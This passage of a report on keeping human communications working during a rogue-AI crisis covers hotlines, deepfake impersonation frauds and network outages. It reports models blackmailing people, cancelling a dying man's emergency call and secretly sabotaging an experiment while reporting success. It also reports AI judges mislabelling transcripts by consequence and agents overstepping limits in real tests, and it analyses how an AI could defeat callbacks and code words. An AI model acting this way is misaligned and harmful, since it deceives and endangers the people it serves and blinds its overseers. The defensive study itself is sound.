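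The companies' published safety policies address parts of the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) notes that Anthropic's policy at the time required incident readiness exercises. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind rule that senior corporate bodies review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The members of those bodies would need a way to confer that the model couldn't read or alter, which might be as simple as a meeting room with no laptops. A readiness exercise could test this by banning email and chat for an afternoon.

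Governments have long prepared for communications to fail in other disasters. The United States set up CISA's Emergency Communications Division in 2007 because of communications problems during the attacks of September 11, 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. It provides training, tools and guidance to federal, state and local agencies. This would be a good foundation for an AI emergency if telephones went dead, but it might be less useful against an AI that could read repair crews' messages and forge others to send them to the wrong town.

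Responders also need to know whom to contact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), a study of the British government's preparations, recommends choosing a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and checking in advance which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators would take part. It cites research by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid, in which responders established these contacts during the crisis. Doing so would be a much bigger problem with a hostile AI on the communications network, because officials who had not met beforehand to exchange code words or cryptographic keys would have to exchange them over a channel that the AI might control.

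*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) recommends a shared operating procedure for AI companies, cloud providers and regulators. Incidents with AI agents in 2026 had exposed poor coordination among these groups. The procedure would define which incidents to report, preserve the evidence and set the terms on which outsiders could examine it. Organisations don't need to trust each other completely to agree on such a procedure. Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders have developed a similar one and coordinated their response to a simulated earthquake.

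### CATALINK

RAND's players wanted a communication line to Beijing. The most detailed proposal for a similar line is CATALINK, a hotline between the leaders of nuclear-armed states, designed by people worried about nuclear war. An early study from the Nautilus Institute (2020) and two partner organisations called for as few components as possible. The Institute for Security and Technology now leads the project.

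The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes how a message would travel. A leader writes a text on the Puck, a simple device that does nothing else. Software called the Broker then chooses a route, such as an always-on mesh network whose stations relay messages over several radio frequencies, so that the message can still arrive if some of them fail. Delivery should take minutes.

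The design is meant to prevent failures that affect every device at once. Each country would build its own devices with parts from suppliers it trusts, so an attacker couldn't compromise all of them through one factory. The code is public and short enough for every government to inspect. A flaw in it could still affect every device, so the designers also want mathematical proofs that the hardware and software do what they should.

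CATALINK would supplement existing hotlines. The Institute for Security and Technology says that some nuclear-armed states have no direct line to each other, and that no hotline connects more than two of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so linking every pair would take 36 separate lines. The institute also lists AI-generated audio and video as a new threat to crisis communication. An impostor can't use a fake voice or face on a text-only device, but the recipient still has to be sure who is holding the other Puck.

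A secure hotline would not correct a leader's false beliefs. If forged evidence had convinced an American president that China was behind the attack on Los Angeles, CATALINK would accurately transmit a false accusation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) warns that crisis channels can fail for diplomatic and policy reasons as well as technical ones, for instance because officials have no procedure for using them. CATALINK would also reach only some of the people RAND's players needed to contact, since it connects national leaders but not the companies that run data centres and power grids.

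The system is still a blueprint. Switzerland and Germany have agreed to support the project through 2027, but neither has nuclear weapons, and CATALINK can't work without the backing of most nuclear-armed countries.

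## AI agents that have blocked or invented messages

The rogue agents in RAND's exercise do not jam telephones or forge briefings, because the designers left that out. Real AI models have blocked and faked communications on a small scale, mostly in simulations with fictional victims. A few have also sent false or hostile messages to real people. The simulations mainly show how a model behaves when someone deliberately gives it the opportunity, while the real incidents happened without anyone planning one.

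### The executive in the server room

In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of whether AI agents would act against the companies using them. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies. Each model had a harmless business goal, could read sensitive information, and could send emails without approval. The researchers then gave it information showing that the company was about to replace it or was changing direction in a way that conflicted with its goal.

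In the best-known scenario, a model could protect itself by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did in 80%.

Another scenario comes closer to cutting people off. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the AI monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it judged unimportant. An executive named Kyle, who was in charge of shutting the AI down, became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. This triggered an automatic call to the emergency services, but the call had to pass through the AI. Most of the models cancelled it, even though, as the technology writer Katie Baker notes, their instructions forbade misusing the power to cancel alerts and warned that it could be dangerous.

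Cancelling the alert is interception, and one cancelled message was enough to kill Kyle because he had no other way to get help in the scenario. In a real building, he would probably have a phone, colleagues nearby and a fire alarm on a separate circuit.

The study also found that in one run, a Claude model forged an automated alert to sabotage a person. An automated alert has no human sender whom anyone could call to check it.

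The researchers said they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in the real world. They had also left the models few alternatives to misbehaving. Each model received a series of signs that it was under threat, was discouraged from discussing them with colleagues, and could reach its goal by misbehaving. The programmer Simon Willison called the server-room scenario "particularly contrived". The artificial set-up is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast of how often AI agents will blackmail people, but a weaker reason to dismiss the results, because a misaligned AI in the middle of a takeover would also expect humans to shut it down and might have few honest ways to prevent it.

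### Newer models and new scenarios

Anthropic says its newer models no longer resort to blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. In Gwern's story, Clippy gets the idea from the same kind of text.

A model that passes an old test may still fail a new one. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in 14 leading models. They invented workplaces, had another AI simulate the people and computers in them, and ran their main scenarios 20 times with each model they compared.

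In one scenario, the AI runs experiments for a research team. It has objected to an experiment that would weaken a model's ability to report on its own state, and the project lead has overruled it. In the clearest case, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment so that it had no effect, then posted a routine report saying the experiment had succeeded. Everyone on the team would have repeated the false report in good faith. The project lead found out because she asked pointed questions before the release, including whether the summary left out any changes, and Gemini admitted what it had done.

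In another scenario, a founder is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 that the investors don't know about. He asks the AI to tidy up a spreadsheet so that nobody who later asks for the file will see the payment. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 for nine of the models.

| Model | Secretly interfered with the experiment | Interfered but told the team | Altered company records for the founder |
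|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that interfered with the experiment nearly always told the team. This is encouraging because people can object to an intervention they know about, or reverse it. An AI trying to stop people from responding to a takeover needs to hide its interference from them.

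However, a model that secretly sabotaged one experiment in ten would still show no sabotage in 20 runs about 12% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also warn against using the results to rank models, because they developed each scenario by testing it on only some of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

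The AI that alters the founder's records is following his instructions, so the deception is partly his. But an assistant that hides evidence whenever its user asks might do the same for an AI that forges the user's request, as ELOPe forges requests in *Avogadro Corp*. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake. In one run, after the founder had told it to stop, it used his laptop to warn investors not to rely on his figures. The warning was justified, but investors might well have wondered who wrote it.

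### AI judges that give false labels

Developers also use AI models as judges to read and label records of what other AIs have done. A label can determine whether a human looks at a record, so a false label can have the same effect as the cancelled alert in the server room.

Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would have helped a government spy on its citizens. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. In one version, the judges also read that developers would use transcripts marked "no" to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of 90 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the judges read instead that developers would use transcripts marked "yes" for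 this training, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the judges seem to have chosen their answers partly for the consequences.

Models from other developers did this much less often, with error rates of about 1% to 14%. The difference may be because every transcript showed a Claude model defending values that the Claude judges share. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%. Letting the judges decline to answer also reduced errors, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong answer 26.7% of the time.

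The judges were protecting refusals that many people would approve of, but an AI with worse aims could use the same position to keep warnings from the people who needed them. If a judge had an 85.6% chance of wrongly clearing each dangerous transcript, independently of the others, at least one of 20 would still reach a human about 96% of the time. But a judge with the same motive for clearing every transcript might clear all 20.

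### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Messages from AI models have sometimes reached real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude models took on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Most of the cases involved gaining access to software or data, but in one, Claude invented a witness to a murder.

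Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Late on 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" of a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but not sending forms.

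The tip entered the police records, but the email announcing it went to a spam folder and nobody read it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing old test logs and stopped the test that day. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, although Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Novaknown counts the delay as 81 days, and for the last nine Anthropic knew about the tip and the police didn't.

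Anthropic thinks Claude wrote the false tip only as example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The empty contact fields fit this explanation, because a liar who wanted the police to believe the tip would probably have given them someone to call. But a detective who read it couldn't have known this and might have spent time investigating.

Authentication would have helped little here. A tip line takes messages from strangers, including anonymous ones, so the police can't require a signature from a known sender or call the sender to confirm. They have to rely on filters and on staff who read the messages. A hotline for reporting AI emergencies would have the same weakness. Suppose it received 10 true warnings and 1,000 false ones in a day, and a spam filter removed 10% of the true warnings and 95% of the false ones. Staff could manage the remaining 59 messages, nine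 of them true. If an AI sent 100,000 false warnings, the nine true ones would be lost among about 5,000 false ones.

Claude models have sent other unwanted messages. Novaknown reports that Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, and that officials processed none of them. In a related test, Claude was supposed to fill out forms and stop before the final step, but it submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without permission. An agent that submits forms or sends messages too readily can confuse people without intending to deceive them.

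Anthropic's attempt to tell the police about the tip took nine days, even though nobody interfered with it. In the Clippy takeover scenario, the AI has more or less won after seven days.

### An attack on a software maintainer

Another agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer to pressure him into accepting its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI broad permissions and tools for personal use. It had proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular code library for drawing graphs, and the maintainer had turned it down. Lynch and colleagues mention the case, known as the MJ Rathbun incident, as a real-life warning.

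The agent didn't block any messages. Its method was closer to Clippy's attack on the security researchers. Clippy forges hateful posts in its victims' names, while this agent wrote about its victim. Both attacks expose someone to harm for doing their job, and the victim can't prevent that harm by checking who sent each message.

The agent was trying to change one person's decision about one piece of code. It had to act publicly, because an attack on someone's reputation works only if people read it, and this one soon became well known. A maintainer in this position can show colleagues the article and explain what happened. If a hundred officials faced such attacks on the same morning, they would probably work out that the attacks were connected, but that might take much of the day.

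### From single acts to a campaign

An AI trying to keep several hundred people from organising would have to block or invent many messages at once, and keep doing so for days. Reaching enough people through the right channels would probably be harder than writing persuasively, since AI already out-argues professional canvassers in experiments. Claude had a web form in Philadelphia, and the OpenClaw agent could publish an article. Neither could have stopped two engineers from ringing each other, whereas ELOPe ran inside the system that carried a whole company's email.

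A campaign of deception also has to hold up when people reply. If a detective had read the Philadelphia tip and tried to question the witness, the deception would have ended. An AI that forges a minister's order needs to be ready for the recipient to call back, and to give the next caller the same answers. It has to keep more stories consistent as it deceives more people.

None of the known incidents comes close to this, even when the AI did something much more serious than sending a form. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told the exercise was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Each case involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to the exercise and never tried to coordinate with other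 agents or hide the evidence.

The model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation explains only part of this. Anthropic found that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access, the same model went beyond the intended limits and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both sets of testers asked the model to break into something and ran it without its usual safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower.

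After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Most of the evidence that such cases are rare therefore comes from the company whose models caused them. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed Anthropic's October disclosures but said they underlined the need for independent verification.

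The fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Here and in Philadelphia, people discovered what the AI had done by reading old logs, which works well for correcting a model's training but would be much too slow against a fast takeover.

Continuous monitoring should be quicker. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses, and no long-term strategic deception. At that rate, a billion responses could contain up to 2,000 lies. These would not stop a government from acting if they were unrelated, but 200 connected lies sent to the right people on the same afternoon might delay it badly, and would hardly change the percentage.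 The finding about strategic deception is therefore more reassuring than the low rate, provided the monitor reports what it detects.

How much an AI could do also depends on the access people give it. Lynch and colleagues note that developers are giving agents more tools and letting them make more decisions without human approval. Anthropic responded to its October findings by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. By contrast, a company that lets one agent manage its email, chat and security alerts would recreate much of the server-room scenario in a real office.

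## Impersonated officials and executives: Rubio, Arup and Ferrari

People who set out to impersonate someone with AI have got much further than the Claude agent that invented a witness for the Philadelphia police. Since 2024 they have imitated a US secretary of state, a finance chief and a prime minister, and some of their victims have paid millions. As far as anyone knows, these attackers didn't control their victims' telephones or email, so the victims could have checked at any time who was contacting them. The cases therefore show how often people check when nothing prevents them.

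### A false Rubio on Signal

In mid-June 2025, somebody impersonating US Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened an account on the encrypted messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The name looks like an official email address, but Signal users can choose any display name. According to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them got voicemails, and one got a text inviting them to talk on Signal.

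The State Department thought the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts. Similar impersonations go back to 2023, and the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes how they usually develop. The impostor chats briefly about something the target knows well and moves the conversation to an encrypted app almost at once. Later, the impostor may ask for money, a copy of a passport, an introduction to a colleague, or a code that gives access to the target's contact list. Introductions and contact lists are especially useful because they make the next person easier to deceive. A few weeks before the Rubio case, someone imitating the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone.

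An official said the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). The department declined to give details, so it is unclear whether a target called to check or just found the messages odd. The department warned every embassy and consulate on 3 July, about two and a half weeks after the account appeared.

### Fifteen transfers at Arup

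Arup, a British engineering firm with more than 18,000 staff, lost about $25 million through a fake video call in which no real conversation was possible. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He then joined a video conference with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. Kong reported in *‘Everyone looked real’* that everyone on the call except him was fake. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts.

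The police concluded that the scammers had recorded the conference in advance, using public video and audio of the finance chief. According to the Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the employee and the fraudster never interacted. The false finance chief gave his instructions, made an excuse to end the meeting and continued by instant message. One question from the employee would probably have exposed the recording, but a police inspector told The Standard that subordinates generally don't interrupt their bosses, and that scammers pretend to be very busy to leave no time for questions.

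The extra faces probably helped too, because five colleagues on a call seem like independent witnesses even though whoever controls the call controls all of them.

According to Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in Britain. He could have checked on any day that week, or before any of the transfers, which averaged about $1.7 million. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, told the World Economic Forum, in *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), that nobody had broken into the company's systems, and called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering".

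### The book question at Ferrari

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They hinted at a big acquisition, told him to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and asked for discretion. Both the number and the profile picture were unfamiliar.

The impostor then phoned the executive. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, reports that the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent exactly right. The caller said he was using a different phone because the matter was confidential. He said the deal might run into problems connected with China and that he needed help with a currency hedge, a trade that protects against changes in exchange rates. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation. He said, "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify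 you," and when he asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

The executive discovered the fraud during the conversation, before he had signed or paid anything. Unlike the employee at Arup, he was speaking to a live caller who had to answer his questions, and he was on first-name terms with the man the caller claimed to be. A finance employee in Hong Kong would find it much more awkward to demand proof of identity from a senior executive 6,000 miles away.

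Ferrari declined to comment on the case, and Arup's name came out only about three months after the police first described the fraud. Other companies have probably kept quiet about similar cases. Impersonations that nobody notices don't appear in the news, so the known cases may make people look better at catching impostors than they are.

### A meeting with Singapore's prime minister

By 2026, scammers were staging whole government meetings. A man in Singapore got a WhatsApp message with a photo of the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to meet Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email asked for urgent funding related to the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. It came from a public email service but included a letter of guarantee, with the prime minister's signature, that promised repayment within 15 business days. The man signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom call.

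The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists the apparent participants, who included Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and a representative of the investment company BlackRock. The apparent officials gave a briefing, and the false prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks. A scammer posing as a lawyer then persuaded the victim to transfer at least S$4.9 million. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the victim later felt that something was wrong, contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May, and learned that he had been deceived. The police gave no date for the first message.

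In the footage, the speakers' lips didn't match their words, all the sound came from a single account, and the distorted background and partly hidden Zoom logo didn't line up with the foreground. These flaws are easy to list afterwards, but a man listening to his prime minister discuss a crisis is unlikely to check which account the sound comes from.

### How well people recognise cloned voices

The Ferrari executive could hear that something was wrong with the voice, but most people can't reliably detect a clone by ear. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recordings of each person. They then tested 604 listeners in two groups.

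One group of 304 people heard pairs of short clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some of the voices were AI-generated. The median listener answered "same" for 83% of the pairs that matched a real voice with its clone, 100% of the pairs of real clips from one person, and 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices. The other group of 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

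An official with this accuracy who judged calls by voice alone would accept about four in ten fake calls and reject a third of the genuine ones. If one call in a hundred were fake, 98% of the calls he rejected would be genuine. During an emergency, rejecting those genuine calls could do more damage than the fakes.

A newer experiment shows why people reject real voices. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 celebrities. When listeners compared two real recordings of the same person from different occasions, they thought they were hearing different people in 31% of responses. When one of the recordings was a clone, the figure was 41%, only ten percentage points higher.

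Knowing a speaker doesn't always help people detect a clone of the speaker's voice. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies, many of which found accuracies between 60% and 80%. But in one, people who knew a university professor correctly identified the professor's cloned voice only 37% of the time. Gohsen and colleagues also had 30 people judge newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task, which generally didn't make them less accurate. A national emergency is much more demanding than that task, so the result is weak evidence that busy officials would stay as accurate under pressure.

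These experiments used recordings, so listeners couldn't question the speaker. At Ferrari, the odd intonation only made the executive suspicious, and the executive confirmed that the caller was an impostor by asking about the book.

### Comparing the checks

| Check | What an attacker needs to defeat it | Drawback in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | Control of the phone network, the directory or the other person's phone | The person may not answer |
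| Question about a shared memory | The two people's old messages, or a way to ask the real person | The real person may have forgotten |
| Code word | To overhear it, find it written down, or trick someone into giving it | Strangers don't have one |
| Signed message | The secret key, or control of the device that uses it | People must exchange keys beforehand |
| Meeting in person | To keep people apart, or to deceive one of them first | Travel takes time |

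Hong Kong's police also suggest asking a caller to turn his head or, in a list published by IFEC (2025), a Hong Kong investor education body, speaking to him in another language. Either test would have exposed Arup's recording, but both are much weaker against a live AI. Greig made a moving fake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software, and although it wasn't very convincing, such tools keep improving. A current AI model also speaks more languages than most finance chiefs, so the language test is most likely to expose it if it replies in one that the real executive doesn't speak.

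Calling back takes little effort, and contacting the real organisation exposed the frauds at Arup and in Singapore, though only after the money had gone. The FBI advises people to find the number themselves, since a number in a suspicious message may reach the impostor. It also advises them to confirm a contact's new number or app through an old one. Ordinary criminals can rarely interfere with these checks. An AI that controlled the telephone network could redirect the call and answer it in the right voice, which would leave the victim more confident than if he had never checked.

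A question about a shared memory exposes an impostor only if the impostor hasn't read about it. The Ferrari question worked because the caller didn't know about the book. If Vigna had recommended it by email, an attacker with his email archive could have found the title in seconds. Attackers do obtain such archives. The FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) describes how Russian intelligence officers pose as a messaging app's support staff and ask officials for the key to their backups. With the key, they can read old private and group messages and take over the account. They can then write from the official's own account, knowing much of what the official and his friends have discussed.

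Asking more questions stops more impostors but also rejects more real colleagues. Suppose an attacker can find written records of 70% of the things two colleagues might ask each other about, and the real colleague has a 90% chance of remembering each answer. The attacker passes one question 70% of the time and three questions 34% of the time, but the real colleague passes all three only 73% of the time. It is better to ask one question about something the two people have only discussed aloud, preferably with no phone in the room.

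An AI may not need the archive. While the Ferrari executive waited for an answer, a second copy of the AI could have rung Vigna in the executive's voice and asked for the title of the book he'd mentioned. Vigna would probably have given it. The same trick can extract a code word, but it is harder if the caller must always give the word and the person answering never does. An AI that rings both people would then get the word from neither. If it can also intercept calls, it can wait until one of them rings the other, answer in the other's place, collect the word and use it. People should therefore use each code word only once, though the AI might still use it before the real caller gets through.

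Digital signatures protect better against an attacker who has read a person's messages. An AI may learn to write exactly like someone from years of his correspondence, but it won't find his secret key there. It would have to steal the key or take over his laptop. Encryption alone doesn't offer this protection. Signal's encryption stops outsiders from reading a message, but a foreign minister who had never exchanged keys with Rubio couldn't tell from the app whose account it was.

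Meeting in person still guards against impersonation, because nobody can yet fake a person's physical presence convincingly. A foreign minister can't fly to Washington over every voicemail, but he can ask the American ambassador to visit, and the ambassador can check with Washington through the embassy's own channels. The meeting confirms the speaker's identity, though what he says may still be wrong.

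The victims at Arup and in Singapore made these checks only after paying. A fixed rule would probably help more than better technology. If every order above a certain size requires a call back, an employee can check without first feeling suspicious or accusing his boss of being an impostor. The same rule could apply to an order that cancels a shutdown.

### Keeping up a lie among people who talk

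The scammers in the Arup, Ferrari and Singapore cases all demanded secrecy. They had to, because the deception would fail as soon as the victim mentioned it to the person they were imitating. A non-disclosure agreement is an easy way to isolate someone, since the victim then avoids talking to others on his own. It would suit an attack on officials well, because people who handle classified information are used to being told not to discuss things.

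Secrecy works less well against people who are organising a response, because they need to talk to each other constantly. If an engineer and a data centre manager are trying to stop an AI, and the AI rings the manager in the engineer's voice to tell him to stand down and keep quiet, the deception may last only until the real engineer rings to ask why the machines are still running.

Criminals also need the lie to last only until the money has moved. An AI that wants to prevent a response has to keep the lie going until nobody can stop the AI, while the people it imitates carry on talking. If a false Rubio tells a foreign minister one thing in the afternoon, the real one might tell reporters the opposite that evening.

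Deceiving many people is harder when they talk to each other, especially if the AI tells them different stories. If ten officials each hear a different account, there are 45 pairs who could compare notes and find a contradiction. With a hundred officials, there are 4,950. The AI could tell everyone the same story, but that story would have to fit what each of them already knows. The AI would remember what it had told everyone much better than a gang of fraudsters could, but it couldn't control what the officials learned from other people unless it isolated them too.

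Checking with colleagues can also mislead. At Arup, the scammers told other employees to attend the meeting as well, according to The Standard. If the victim had asked one of them about it, that colleague might have said that the finance chief had written to them too. The victim needed to ask someone the scammers could not reach, and the head office was the obvious choice.

Once someone discovers an impersonation, the news can spread quickly. The Rubio impostor approached at least five people, and the State Department responded by warning every diplomatic post and suggesting that staff warn outside partners too. Singapore's police published a warning on the day the victim learned the truth. But warnings don't reach everyone in time. The Singapore police had already issued one on 6 May, and more cases followed.

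A warning about impostors also makes people doubt genuine calls. Any foreign minister who heard about the fake Rubio had a reason to hesitate when the real one called. A thief gains nothing from a failed fraud, but an AI trying only to delay a response could benefit even from fakes that people catch. Suppose an official has to call twenty network operators, and each insists on calling back, which takes 15 minutes. Done one at a time, the checks alone take five hours, even if every call that day is genuine.

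## Failed networks: Rogers in Canada and Viasat in Ukraine

Calling back on a known number exposes most impostors, but both people need a working phone. Two large networks failed in 2022, one by accident and one under attack. On 8 July, engineers at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, brought down their own network with a faulty update. Earlier that year, on 24 February, Russian hackers disabled thousands of Viasat satellite modems in Ukraine about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border.

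### A deleted filter

At 4:43 on a Friday morning, Rogers staff deleted a filter while tidying the settings of some routers, the machines that direct traffic through a network. The filter had limited how much routing information these routers passed on. Without it, they flooded the network's core routers with routing information, and the core routers, which had no protection against overload, crashed within minutes.

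More than 12 million customers lost service for about a day, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian telecoms regulator, the CRTC. Mobile phones, home phones, internet and cable television all stopped because they ran through the same core. A family with a Rogers mobile and a Rogers landline could therefore lose both ways of calling for help at once. Xona Partners don't consider the shared core a design flaw, since many operators build their networks this way to balance cost and performance. But when a fault hit only Rogers' mobile network in April 2021, landlines and home internet kept working.

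The deletion was part of the sixth step of a seven-step upgrade. Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating as the earlier steps succeeded. By the sixth step the rating was "low", so the change did not require laboratory testing. Officials in *AI 2027* similarly trust Agent-5 more with each month that passes without incident.

### Repairing a network without a network

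Engineers normally fix routers remotely, through a separate management network. Rogers' management network ran over the core that had just crashed, so engineers at home couldn't log in. The company's operations centre had no backup connection from another provider. Staff took just over two hours to reach the centre, and others had to travel to distant sites to access the equipment.

Rogers' staff also had trouble reaching each other, because most of them relied on Rogers for their phones and internet. The company had prepared for this in 2015 by agreeing to exchange SIM cards with its rivals Bell and TELUS. Rogers told the regulator in its *Response to RFIs* (2022) that the cards let staff begin communicating in the early hours and that employees gathered at agreed rally points. But Xona Partners found that Rogers had too few cards and sent more to its remote sites only about five hours into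 the outage.

Both accounts are probably true. The few people who had the right card could talk to each other almost at once, while everyone else had to wait for someone to drive one over. Rogers also struggled to summon people to the rally points, since most of them had no working phone. A standing rule to go to the nearest rally point when all phones fail would remove the need to call people.

The engineers then needed about 14 hours to find the cause. They couldn't see the error logs at first, and Rogers had made several changes that night, so they first concentrated on the wrong routers. At about six in the morning, Rogers' technology chief warned his counterparts at Bell and TELUS to watch for cyberattacks, much as RAND's players had to consider several culprits at once. Nobody was hiding anything from the engineers, and an AI that erased the logs or planted false ones might have stretched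 the search to several days.

Bell and TELUS offered to help, but Rogers couldn't move its customers to their networks because the failure of its core network had cut off access to the databases that identify its subscribers. Rogers also thought that no rival could have absorbed its more than ten million phones at once.

### Emergency calls and card payments

Other companies run the networks that deliver 9-1-1 calls in Canada, and those networks worked normally all day, but many Rogers customers couldn't reach them. A mobile phone with no signal looks for another company's network when someone dials 9-1-1, but Rogers' masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that couldn't carry the call. iNFOnews reports that Rogers considered switching the masts off, but the failed core made this impossible.

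Some calls got through on older parts of the network, and some newer phones switched to another company's network automatically. Customers could also have removed their SIM cards, which makes a phone use the strongest available signal for an emergency call, but Rogers didn't tell them this during the outage. A channel that appears to work can be worse than one that has clearly failed, because people keep trying it.

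Rogers was also slow to warn others. It told the 9-1-1 networks after nearly four hours and its customers 15 minutes later, on Twitter. The company that distributes Canada's emergency alerts learned of the outage from media reports and had to contact Rogers. Four alerts issued in Saskatchewan that day, at least one of them about a dangerous person, never reached phones on the Rogers network.

Canada's debit payments failed as well. Interac, which runs the debit network, handles nearly 25 million transactions on such a day. Its redundant networks had separate circuits but turned out to depend on Rogers too. In The Logic's *Rogers leaves massive service outage unexplained*, a seller at a Montreal convention said his terminal had completed one debit payment and failed on four or five others, while every credit card worked. Interac finished adding a second network provider in June 2023.

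Smaller services within the Rogers group show the value of a backup from elsewhere.

| Service | Backup | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sportsnet's live captions | None outside Rogers' phone lines | Unavailable |
| Citytv's live captions | Spare landlines | Unaffected |
| Three radio stations in Kitchener | Another internet connection | Back after 19 minutes |
| A radio station in London, Ontario | An MP3 player at the transmitter | No live programmes for about eight hours |
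| Rogers Bank's staff | Other companies' phones and internet | Kept monitoring the bank's systems |

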